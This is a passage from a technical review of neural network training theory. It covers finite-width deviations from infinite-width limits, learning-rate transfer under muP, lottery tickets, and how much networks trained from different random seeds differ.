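The noise can also keep probability circulating in a steady state, which requires only that as much probability enters each region as leaves it. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) distinguishes steady states with lasting circulation from those in which every flow balances its reverse. With a quadratic loss and constant noise, circulation appears whenever the main directions of the noise and the curvature do not line up. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) gives a two-dimensional example in which the weights circle around a saddle point, so the most likely weights are not at a minimum of the loss.

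If the strength of the noise varies with the weights, even the exponential form can fail. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) cites results showing that when the noise depends only on the value of the loss, the steady-state probability is a power of the loss. It adds that the general form was unknown.

### How similar are the trained networks?

Gradient-trained and Bayesian networks could learn similar functions even though the steady states of their weights differ. Ringel cites a 2021 paper by Mingard and colleagues for the argument that stochastic gradient descent is roughly Bayesian. Vaintrob and Greenspan write that Bayesian experiments often find structures similar to those found by gradient-based training, but neither they nor Ringel give a number for the similarity.

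The more specific evidence is mixed. Gromov's networks learned modular addition by ordinary gradient descent, and their weights have the wave form that the Bayesian theory predicts. But in the fixed-feature ReLU example, the two methods give clearly different means, even for infinitely wide networks.

Ringel also argues that there is no obvious reason for training to get stuck, or to need exponentially long to reach equilibrium, when a network has many more weights than examples. The hard cases described by Barbier and colleagues have about as many examples as weights, so they do not contradict this.

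## Finite width: predicted errors and measured agreement

The wide-limit theories replace an average over N neurons with its expected value. In a network of finite width, this causes two kinds of error. The learned function varies with the random draw of the starting weights, typically by order 1/√N. Its average over many draws also differs from the wide limit, by order 1/N. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces the first error but not the second.

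### Why many narrow networks do not equal one wide network

A ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed features shows both errors. Suppose we train it on one input of length 1 with label 1, and subtract the starting function so that the output begins at zero. The error at time t is then e^(−Kt), where K is the tangent kernel at the training input. K is an average over the N neurons, in which neuron i contributes aᵢ² + hᵢ² if its pre-activation hᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. With standard normal weights, each contribution has mean 1 and variance 3, so K has mean 1 and standard deviation √(3/N), which is 0.17 for 100 neurons and 0.017 for 10,000.

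A network with an unusually small K learns slowly, and one with a large K learns fast. These differences do not cancel in the average error, because a slow network falls behind by more than an equally fast one gets ahead. Expanding around K = 1 gives

average of e^(−Kt) ≈ e^(−t) (1 + 3t²/(2N)).

The shift is proportional to the variance of K, which is why it is of order 1/N.

At t = 5, the wide limit predicts an error of 0.0067. The expected error is 42 per cent higher than this if we average the outputs of 100 networks of 100 neurons each, but only 0.4 per cent higher for a single network of 10,000 neurons. The random variation is similar in both cases, roughly a tenth of the predicted error, because the total number of neurons is the same.

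The size of these errors depends on details of the starting weights' distribution that don't matter in the infinite-width limit. If the outgoing weights are +1 or −1 with equal probability instead of Gaussian, K still has mean 1, but the variance of one neuron's contribution falls from 3 to 2 because aᵢ² no longer varies. The distribution of the network's output before training also depends on such details. *Wide Neural Networks* (Carvalho, Costa and colleagues, 2023) expands this distribution in powers of 1/√N for one hidden layer, and the first two corrections depend on the third and fourth moments of a single neuron's contribution. In a simulation with 300 neurons and very skewed starting weights, the output was clearly non-Gaussian.

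### Depth divided by width

In a deep network, each layer passes its random error on to the next, which adds its own. Consider again the untrained ReLU network with σ_w² = 2. In the wide limit, the variance q of the pre-activations is the same in every layer. At width N, each layer multiplies q by a random factor, the average over N neurons of 2z² for positive z and zero for negative z, where z is a standard normal variable. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/N. The factors of different layers are independent, so after L layers the variance of q, relative to its squared mean, is

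(1 + 5/N)^L − 1 ≈ e^(5L/N) − 1.

The standard deviation of q depends only on the ratio of depth to width. It is 16 per cent for both five layers of 1,000 neurons and fifty layers of 10,000. It rises to 53 per cent for fifty layers of 1,000 neurons, and to more than 300 per cent for fifty layers of 100.

*How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) reviews work showing that the same rule holds for fully connected networks in general, with corrections becoming important once depth grows in proportion to width. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every step, deviate from the infinite-width predictions much sooner, after about √N steps for N neurons, or about 100 steps for 10,000 neurons. They deviate sooner because the largest eigenvalue of a finite random matrix differs slightly from its limiting value, and a recurrent network multiplies its signal by the same slightly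 wrong factor each time, whereas the independent errors of separate layers partly cancel.

Residual connections help when a network is deep relative to its width. Simon and colleagues list the depth-to-width ratio as a concern for networks without residual connections, and they cite a proof that some pairs of limits can be taken in either order if one scales the network sensibly.

### Fluctuations when the features move

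In the example with fixed features, the kernel K stayed constant during training. When the features change, a fluctuation in K changes the training errors, which in turn change K. Bordelon and Pehlevan work out this feedback in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*.

The calculation starts from the same integral of exp(NS) that leads to the equations of dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). Near its stationary point, S is approximately quadratic, so the kernels and errors of a finite network have a nearly Gaussian distribution around their infinite-width values. The covariance is Σ/N, where Σ is minus the inverse of the Hessian of S. The cubic terms of S skew the distribution and shift its mean by order 1/N.

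Two ingredients determine Σ. The first, κ, is the variance that each kernel would have, apart from the factor 1/N, if the neurons were independent draws from the equations for a typical neuron. At time zero it is the variance of the starting kernel, which acts as the source of the noise. The second, D, collects the responses of the summary statistics to each other, for instance how much a small change in the error at one time changes the kernel later. The result is

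Σ = D⁻¹ κ (D⁻¹)ᵀ.

For fixed features and one training example with label y, this gives the error a variance across seeds of κy²t²e^(−2t)/N, if K is 1 in the wide limit. The variance starts at zero, peaks at t = 1 and returns to zero as every network fits the label. In the ReLU example, where κ = 3, the standard deviation peaks at about 6 per cent of the label for 100 neurons. For ten training examples, the corresponding prediction closely matched an ensemble of 500 ReLU networks with 100 neurons each.

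Feature learning can damp the noise, as it does in a linear network with one hidden layer and one training example. Under gradient flow, K² − 4γ₀²f² stays constant in this network. The output f starts near zero and ends at the target y, so the final kernel is √(K₀² + 4γ₀²y²), where K₀ is the starting kernel. The second term is the same for every seed. If K₀ is typically 2, y = 1 and γ₀ = 3, the final kernel is typically about 6.3, and a starting kernel 10 per cent above its typical value raises the final kernel by only about 1 per cent.

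Bordelon and Pehlevan found a similar effect in 1,000 tanh networks with 256 neurons, each trained on a single example. The variance of the kernel rose briefly and then fell below its starting value. Predictions at a new input continued to differ between seeds after training, but by less when γ₀ was larger. When they changed the width, the average squared deviation from DMFT scaled as 1/N for every summary statistic they tracked. All this assumes that the seeds end up near the same solution. (The next section covers tasks where they do not.)

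In deeper networks, the feature kernels accumulate noise from layer to layer on the forward pass, and the gradient kernels accumulate it on the backward pass. Strong feature learning can then temporarily increase the variance of the training error. In a linear network of depth four, a larger γ₀ raised the peak of this variance, but still lowered the final variance of the tangent kernel relative to its squared mean.

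With a large learning rate η, the kernel of a rich network can grow to about 2/η and then oscillate around that value, which researchers call the edge of stability. In networks of 500 neurons trained on one example, the variance between seeds shrank even after the kernel reached this point.

The expansion is less reliable when there are many training examples. For a linear network with one hidden layer and P perpendicular inputs, each of the P errors fluctuates separately, with variance of order 1/N. Together these fluctuations add a term of order P/N to the squared error, even if the total size of the labels stays fixed, while the average shifts only by order 1/N. The expansion therefore breaks down once P is comparable to N. In online learning, the same applies with the number of inputs in place of P.

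Computation is another obstacle, because the matrix of second derivatives has on the order of P⁴T⁴ entries for P examples and T time steps, or 10¹² for ten examples and 100 steps.

### An image network at fixed γ₀

Since the full calculation was infeasible for a realistic task, Bordelon and Pehlevan tested only its predictions about scaling. They trained depth-six convolutional ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, with γ₀ = 0.2 and eight networks at each width. Wider networks had lower training and test errors, and averaging the outputs of the eight narrow networks did not bring their errors down to those of the wider networks.

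The remaining difference in training loss was almost entirely in how fast it fell. When time was measured in units of the decay time from an exponential fit to each ensemble's loss, the training curves for different widths coincided. The paper attributes the slower learning of narrow networks to a shift in the average tangent kernel.

For wide networks, the fitted rate changed linearly with 1/N, as predicted. At about 100 channels and below, a quadratic term became noticeable. On a smaller subset of CIFAR-10, the linear term was enough, which is consistent with the theory failing at larger widths when there are more examples. Larger values of γ₀ reduced the variation between networks of width 64 but had little effect on accuracy over the range tested.

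### The order of limits

Most theorems about wide networks fix the training set, the training time and the depth before letting the width N go to infinity. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025), for example, states its width limit for a fixed depth and a fixed number of steps. In practice, people usually train wider models for longer and on more data.

The wide limit can predict the average error poorly when training time grows with width. In the ReLU example with one training point, the relative shift of the average error is 3t²/(2N), which vanishes at any fixed time t as the width N grows. If t grows as √N instead, the average error tends to about 4.5 times the value that the wide limit predicts, although both errors are tiny by then.

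Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, argue that in the fixed-feature regime the average change in the tangent kernel is of order 1/N at any fixed time. They count the powers of N in averages over the starting weights, with the help of diagrams that physicists use for Gaussian integrals. The counting rule is a conjecture, which they prove for linear networks and a few other cases and check numerically at widths from 128 to 8,192.

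The rule implies that all time derivatives of the kernel are of order 1/N at the start of training. To extend this to later times, Dyer and Gur-Ari sum infinitely many derivatives and assume that the sum and the infinite-width limit can be taken in either order. They also use the rule to truncate the infinite chain of averages described in the first section. Later members of the chain are smaller by powers of 1/N, so the first four, starting with the output itself, are enough to calculate the first correction.

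For one hidden layer, Carvalho and colleagues removed the restriction to a fixed time by proving that, with high probability, the output and the kernel stay within order 1/√N of the wide limit throughout training, up to a logarithmic factor. The training error decays exponentially in this regime, so the weights stop moving before large deviations can build up. The result still assumes a fixed training set. When the features move, no comparable guarantee holds in general, and the bounds of Mei and colleagues allow the gap between the finite network and its limit to grow exponentially with time.

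Developers train large language models under very different conditions, with widths of around 10,000 and trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Simon and colleagues point out that computing power is used most efficiently when the data grow in proportion to the number of weights. At fixed depth that number grows as the square of the width, N², so the data grow much faster than the width. A network that is infinitely wide compared with its training set can fit the data perfectly, and therefore cannot reproduce scaling laws, the power laws by which the loss of real models falls with their size. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* similarly describes the usual wide limit as accurate for convolutional networks on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but too optimistic when data are plentiful relative to model size.

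An alternative is to take a limit in which several quantities grow together. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* does this for linear networks, with the number of examples and the number of inputs each kept at a finite ratio to the width. The results can differ qualitatively from those of the usual limit, as the previous section showed for Bayesian networks. In the Bayesian networks that *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) studies, for example, training changes the distance between two classes in the hidden layer only if the number of examples grows in proportion to the width.

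### Comparing networks of different widths

In the most detailed comparison across widths, *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained image and language networks in the maximal-update scaling, mostly without repeating data. They could not train an infinitely wide network, so they used the widest one as a substitute and checked whether differences from it shrank steadily as width increased.

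On CIFAR-5m, a version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, residual networks with only 128 channels followed almost the same loss curve as wider ones for one pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, about 512 channels were nearly enough for similar agreement over four passes. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, needed a width of about 4,000 to match wider ones over one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

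The agreement extended to feature kernels, outputs on individual test inputs, and attention matrices, which record how strongly a transformer connects each token to the others. The pre-activations in the last block of a residual network were Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, with a distribution of nearly the same shape at different widths. This supports the mean-field picture even for a network where nobody could apply the equations directly.

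On harder tasks, the agreement did not last throughout training. The narrowest networks departed from the common loss curve first, so the width needed to follow the limit increases with training time. Ensembles of narrow networks also did worse than single wide networks, and the gap was larger for ImageNet and language than for CIFAR-5m.

Vyas and colleagues fitted the loss late in training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with the formula D + CN^(−β), where N is the width. The excellent fit suggests that the loss does approach a limit D as the width grows. But β differed between the tasks and was far from 1, whereas an expansion around the infinite-width limit predicts β = 1 for every task. The theory of finite-width fluctuations therefore seems to describe early training and easy tasks, and a different theory is needed for late training on harder tasks.

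Part of the shift comes from the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. The eigenvalues were almost the same at different widths, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which are learned slowly.

Networks of different widths agreed less closely when they trained on repeated data. After many passes over 200,000 images, the networks' very small training losses still differed at the largest widths, although their test losses converged. When half the labels were wrong, some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wider ones.

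### Transferring learning rates to wider models

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on language models is less direct and concerns the best learning rate. If training under the maximal-update scaling (μP) approaches a limit as the width grows, the best learning rate should approach a limit too. One can then find it on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. Under the default scaling, the best rate keeps falling as the width grows. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), earlier work had already transferred settings to language models the size of GPT-3, and researchers conjectured that the feature-learning limit was the main reason the transfer worked.

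Recent tests mostly support transfer of the best learning rate across width. In *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), the best rate was the same at every width for three designs of small language model, although the tests used only two seeds. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also found good transfer across width in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks for each token. But the best rate was smaller for longer runs, as one would expect if the wide limit holds only for a fixed training time.

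Other results are less favourable. In *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025), the best learning rate drifted slightly upwards with width, possibly because the models were very deep for their width. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found a noticeable shift in GPT-2 models trained with Muon, but using the narrow model's rate barely increased the loss because the loss depended so little on the learning rate. The shift could still matter at larger widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that transfer works mainly early in training unless one also adjusts the weight decay.

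The clearest failure of learning-rate transfer comes from image models. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) chose a learning rate on a CIFAR network of width 128 and depth 12, then used it on ImageNet. The rate worked well for wider models of the same depth, but a much deeper model learned too slowly and fitted even its training data worse than the alternatives did. The theory behind μP covers only width, so this result does not contradict it, but it does limit the theory's usefulness.

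Successful transfer is also weaker evidence for the wide limit than it may seem. The loss is flat near the best learning rate, so a small error δ in the rate raises the loss by only about δ². If the best rate differs from its limit by order 1/N, transferring it raises the loss by order 1/N², even though the loss itself may still differ from its limit by order 1/N. Simon and colleagues accept that the asymptotic theory does not fully explain why transfer works so well at practical widths. They cite evidence that the best rate depends mostly on a few properties of the network that converge quickly as the width grows.

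*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that μP transfers hyperparameters well even though its assumptions do not hold. Most of the benefit seems to come from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Raising that rate alone in the default scheme produced nearly the same quality of transfer. In *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts*, hyperparameters also transferred well under a simplified scheme that does not guarantee feature learning.

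### Do wide limits describe real networks?

Simon and colleagues defend wide limits with their Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a real network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, much as a computer simulation on a finite grid approximates the equations of fluid flow. On this view, larger networks work better because they approximate the limit more closely, though they require more computation. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. Refuting it would require finding a general benefit of finite size that cannot be obtained any other way.

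Finite width has two possible benefits. The first is feature learning, since only finite networks learn features when the factor in front of the sum is 1/√N. A commenter on the forum LessWrong recommends the book by Roberts and Yaida, which builds a theory of feature learning on this effect. However, infinitely wide networks also learn features when the factor is 1/N. The second possible benefit is that the narrow ensembles did better with wrong labels, though stopping the training of the wide networks earlier might have the same effect.

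The measurements support the hypothesis for image tasks and for the early training of language models, where the loss, outputs and hidden features all converge at practical widths. The support is weaker for long training runs. A limit may still exist for long runs, but data and width would probably have to grow together, and no theory of this kind yet covers a realistic language model.

In spring 2026, the LessWrong writer LawrenceC reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues in *Quick Paper Review*, arguing that the theory has mostly explained facts that were already known. LawrenceC regards μP as the main exception, but thinks people could have found it by experiment or from simple toy models, and reports hearing from engineers that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models. One commenter suggested that if such a sophisticated theory of training cannot explain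 the best models, the missing part is probably a theory of the data. LawrenceC replied that there was no guarantee a theory of data would be any more useful.

Dmitry Vaintrob defended wide limits in the comments on another of LawrenceC's posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. Vaintrob compared them to the partial theories of early twentieth-century physics, none of which could explain the sun alone, but which physicists eventually combined with simple examples and better instruments into a theory that could. Vaintrob also argued for mean-field theory on the grounds that it reproduces how networks learn to generalise in modular addition, whereas fixed-kernel theory does not. LawrenceC replied that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from, and that deep learning theory has only very rudimentary equivalents of that knowledge.

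LawrenceC partly retracted the criticism a few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the work on signal propagation, mean-field limits and Tensor Programs, LawrenceC concluded that this tradition has made cumulative progress and predictions that experiments have confirmed, but still considers it far from established that any theory will explain why large networks generalise or which features they learn.

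## When the particular draw of the weights decides what is learned

The fluctuations in the previous section shrink as 1/√N because every seed ends near the same solution. But some tasks have several equally good solutions, and two networks whose starting weights are drawn from the same distribution can end at different ones. Making the networks wider does not necessarily make them reach the same solution.

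### A ball on a ridge

A ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys will roll into one of them, and a tiny push decides which. Equations for averages can behave in the same way. Suppose that either of two features could solve a task alone, and that their strengths x and y obey

dx/dt = x(1 − x − 2y), dy/dt = y(1 − y − 2x).

Each feature slows the other's growth more than its own. If their strengths x and y start exactly equal, both settle at 1/3, which is an unstable equilibrium. Near this point, any small difference between them grows as e^(t/3), and eventually one feature reaches strength 1 while the other vanishes.

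A wider network starts with a smaller random difference, so it takes longer to leave the ridge, as on the plateaus of student networks described earlier, but half of all draws still lead to each valley. The average final value of x over many seeds is 1/2, although no single network ends there. In the wide-limit equations the difference starts at zero, so the solution stays on the ridge and gives the wrong final result.

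### Which frequencies survive in modular addition

Networks that learn to add modulo a prime p represent the numbers as waves, as in the Bayesian phase transition described earlier. There are (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies, and none is better than the others, because renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a hand-built network of this kind, with 256 neurons and p = 97, that worked equally well with sequential or random frequencies.

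Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked which frequencies a trained network keeps. They used p = 59, which allows 29 frequencies. Their network has an embedding of 128 trainable weights for each number and passes the two numbers' embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A random embedding contains all 29 frequencies at roughly similar strength, but usually only three to five remain after training with strong weight decay.

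Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, redrawing the other layers and the choice of training examples each time. A frequency's signal, the squared size of its wave in the starting embedding, had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which the frequency survived. Single runs are harder to predict than these survival rates. The same embedding could lead to different survivors, so a strong starting signal improves a frequency's chances without guaranteeing its survival.

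They also changed the signals directly. A frequency they made much stronger than the rest before training almost always survived, and one they made much weaker rarely did. This is good evidence that a frequency's starting signal causally affects whether it survives.

How fast a signal changes in the first few steps, which Ding and colleagues call its gradient, also helps to predict survival. A linear classifier that used the signal and the gradient at step 4 separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. If three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always guessing "dead" is right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless its data contained a larger share of survivors.

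He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain the competition inside a single neuron. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and let D be the mismatch between the phases of the two waves. While the weights are small, and with squaring as the activation,

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D, dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

and a third equation turns D towards zero. The frequencies do not interact at this stage. One of them wins because it grows faster as it gets stronger.

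If D = 0 and α² = 2β², for example, then dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one frequency starts 10 per cent stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only tenfold by the time the stronger one has grown 100-fold. Under ordinary exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at 10 per cent. A large starting strength and a small starting mismatch are therefore the best predictors of which frequency wins. When all the strengths start equal, He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the smallest mismatch wins.

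Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive similar equations and add weight decay, which eliminates frequencies that grow too slowly. In a very small but encouraging test, they ran the simplified equations and a real network from identical starting weights, with p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 per cent of these. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would succeed about a third of the time.

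These lotteries inside neurons do not necessarily make whole networks differ. In He and colleagues' main experiment, with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, each neuron kept a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that 1,024 neurons trained on a related task were divided almost equally among the frequencies. He and colleagues also prove that if each frequency has the same number of neurons and the phases are evenly spread, the network's output does not depend on which neuron has which frequency. For inputs x and y, the output then peaks at the correct sum, with two smaller peaks at 2x and 2y.

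Only a few frequencies survive in the networks of Ding and colleagues, probably because all the neurons in a network take their input from the same embedding. The random selection of frequencies therefore happens once per network instead of once per neuron, so there are no independent selections to average over.

Other properties of the solution can be predictable even when its frequencies are not. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a layer's 256 neurons perform the computation. With the Adam optimiser, the number was about 154 and varied little between seeds. When they gave every neuron a gradient of equal size, the number rose to about 254, although the networks still used waves to add.

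The task can also determine what the network learns first. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the number encoding contained three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the strongest first.

### Lottery tickets

Earlier experiments suggested that individual starting weights matter in image networks too. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. They usually repeated this several times, removing a fraction of the weights each time. For comparison, they also trained networks with the same remaining connections but newly drawn starting weights.

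On handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21 per cent of the weights left, trained from its original starting weights, reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the same subnetwork trained from redrawn weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork, with its original starting weights, a winning ticket. They conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets.

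The effect of a particular draw is hard to express through the averages in the earlier sections, which treat neurons as interchangeable and often ignore individual weights. As a control in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) shuffled the starting values of the surviving weights within each layer, which leaves the layer's histogram of weights, and therefore its variance, unchanged. The shuffled networks trained worse than the original tickets, so the result depended on which connection had which value.

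For a single wide hidden layer, one could in principle add the list of removed connections to each neuron's coordinates and follow the density of neurons in this larger space. That density would record how the removed connections relate to the starting weights, a relation that redrawing the weights would destroy. But the space would have hundreds of dimensions even for small images.

Zhou and colleagues then found that most of the detail in the starting weights did not matter. Shuffled or redrawn weights worked much better when each weight kept its original sign. Even giving all the surviving weights in a layer the same size and keeping their original signs worked as well as using the original values. The networks were small, with at most six convolutional layers.

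The choice of connections also carries information from the first round of training. By choosing suitable connections and giving the weights a constant size, Zhou and colleagues got 86 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits without training the weights. A ticket's success therefore depends only partly on luck in the original draw.

In larger networks, the advantage of the original start mostly disappeared. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, report the following test accuracies at standard learning rates, in per cent:

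| Network and images | Full network | Pruned, original start | Pruned, redrawn start |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

The tickets for the two CIFAR-10 networks worked when the learning rate was lower or increased gradually. A more general remedy was to rewind the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), rewinding to 4.4 per cent of the way through training allowed 70 per cent of ResNet-50's weights to be removed without losing accuracy.

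To see what changes in those early steps, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network and trained them on the same examples in different random orders. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between those of the two trained copies. When they made the copies before training began, the error along this line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. When they made the copies later, after 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20 and 20 per cent for ResNet-50, the error stayed flat. For the larger networks, then, the starting weights alone do not determine which low-error region training reaches, because the order of the examples can change it.

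Recent work mostly focuses less on the original draw and more on what training adds to it. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) transfers the surviving connections and their signs from a trained subnetwork to any random start, and the network trained from that start generalises well. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that both the connections and the starting weights matter in Bayesian networks. But for two common image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, redrawing the weights gave about the same accuracy as the ticket.

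*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) shows how an average over the starting weights can fail to distinguish a lottery ticket from a randomly pruned network. The features its toy network learns are recognisable patterns of signs, so one can count the places where the starting weights almost match such a pattern. Overall, the share of places with a near-match was 37 per cent in both the ticket and the randomly pruned network. But at the places where each network later formed its features, the share was 69 per cent in the ticket and 55 per cent in the random one.

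### How much do separately seeded networks differ?

*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes between comparing networks by their accuracy, by their answers, and by their outputs. Two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and two that give the same answers can do so with very different degrees of confidence. Two networks have learned the same function only if their outputs agree on every input, as the definition of equivalence in the first section requires.

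Differences in accuracy between seeds are usually small. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that a gap of half a percentage point was ordinary. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that some seeds gave networks with accuracy above 95 per cent, when the average was 94.42. But it argues that these networks were hardly any better on new images, and scored higher only by chance on the particular images in the test set.

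Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of the 10,000 images in a test set are so ambiguous that each network has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, while all networks agree on the rest. The standard deviation of the accuracy would then be only 0.16 percentage points, yet any two networks would disagree on about 500 images. The best-scoring of 5,000 seeds would be about 0.6 points above average purely by chance.

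Real networks can learn different functions when training is repeated. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) finds that predictions differ substantially between repeated runs on three standard image datasets, even for images that a network classified correctly. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), networks from three random starts computed nearly the same function early in training and diverged only later. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) concludes that different starts lead to distinct kinds of solution, which explains why combining their predictions helps. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) finds that perturbing a network during training also changes the function it learns, and that earlier or larger perturbations change it more.

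The differences can be larger on unfamiliar inputs. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), accuracy on a new style of image ranged from 81.2 to 87.1 per cent over three seeds with Adam, but only from 86.5 to 87.7 with momentum. On a dataset of product reviews, the seed made little difference with either optimiser. Three seeds are too few for firm conclusions.

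Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that networks trained with different seeds could split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed, on tasks such as handling longer sequences than those seen in training. The starting weights need not cause such a split, since *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) also found two groups among networks that all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples.

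Some of these differences between seeds come from the networks themselves rather than from the choice of test set. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. For handwritten digits, the correlation between seeds' scores on two separate test sets was at least 0.97. On another dataset it fell as low as 0.31, so a seed's good result there is much weaker evidence that it will do well on new data.

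The evidence suggests that language models' average behaviour is more consistent across seeds than their individual predictions. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to each next token. These became similar early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did, and agreement was better for common words than for rare ones. In both studies, the seed can affect more than the starting weights, so the results do not isolate the effect of the initial draw.

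### Would better summary statistics predict the outcome?

A defender of macroscopic descriptions can reply that the variance was the wrong statistic. The outcome may become predictable again if we also record how strongly each candidate feature is present at the start.

This works very well for some problems. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, study how several trial vectors learn to match several hidden ones from noisy data. Once the overlap between a trial vector and a hidden vector is large enough, it suppresses every other overlap involving either vector. The next overlap can then grow.

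*Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) turns this into a rule for predicting the matches. The largest entry in a table of the starting overlaps gives the first match. Crossing out its row and column leaves a smaller table, whose largest entry gives the next match, and so on. Suppose that the hidden vectors A and B are equally strong. The first trial vector has overlaps of 0.012 with B and 0.009 with A, and the second has 0.011 with B and 0.004 with A. These four overlaps are enough to predict the result, however many components the vectors have. The first trial vector learns B, so the second must learn A, although it started closer to B.

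The reduction is less clear in modular addition. Ding and colleagues replace the 7,552 weights of an embedding with 29 signals, but these give only each signal's odds of survival. He and colleagues' equations predict more, but they need two strengths and a phase mismatch for each of 11 frequencies, or 33 numbers for a neuron with 46 weights.

The greater drawback is that one must know the candidate features in advance. The rule for trial vectors requires the hidden vectors, which are the solution to the problem. In modular addition, researchers knew to look for waves because they had already examined the internals of trained networks.

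Wang and colleagues partly remove this objection by deriving the waves from the training data. For each value of one input, they tabulate how often each value of the other input occurs with each answer. In modular addition these tables are all shifts of one another, and waves are the patterns that every shift only multiplies by a constant. The same method predicts a different set of patterns for XOR of the binary digits of two numbers, and trained networks developed them. But the derivation assumes small starting weights and an exact symmetry in the task. Photographs and ordinary text have no comparable symmetry from which to derive a complete list of features.

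Even a complete list of the relevant statistics of the starting weights would not be enough to predict what is learned if the order of the examples can still change the outcome. In the experiment by Frankle and colleagues, copies of ResNet-50 no longer ended in different regions once they had shared about the first fifth of training, so one would have to measure the features at that point.
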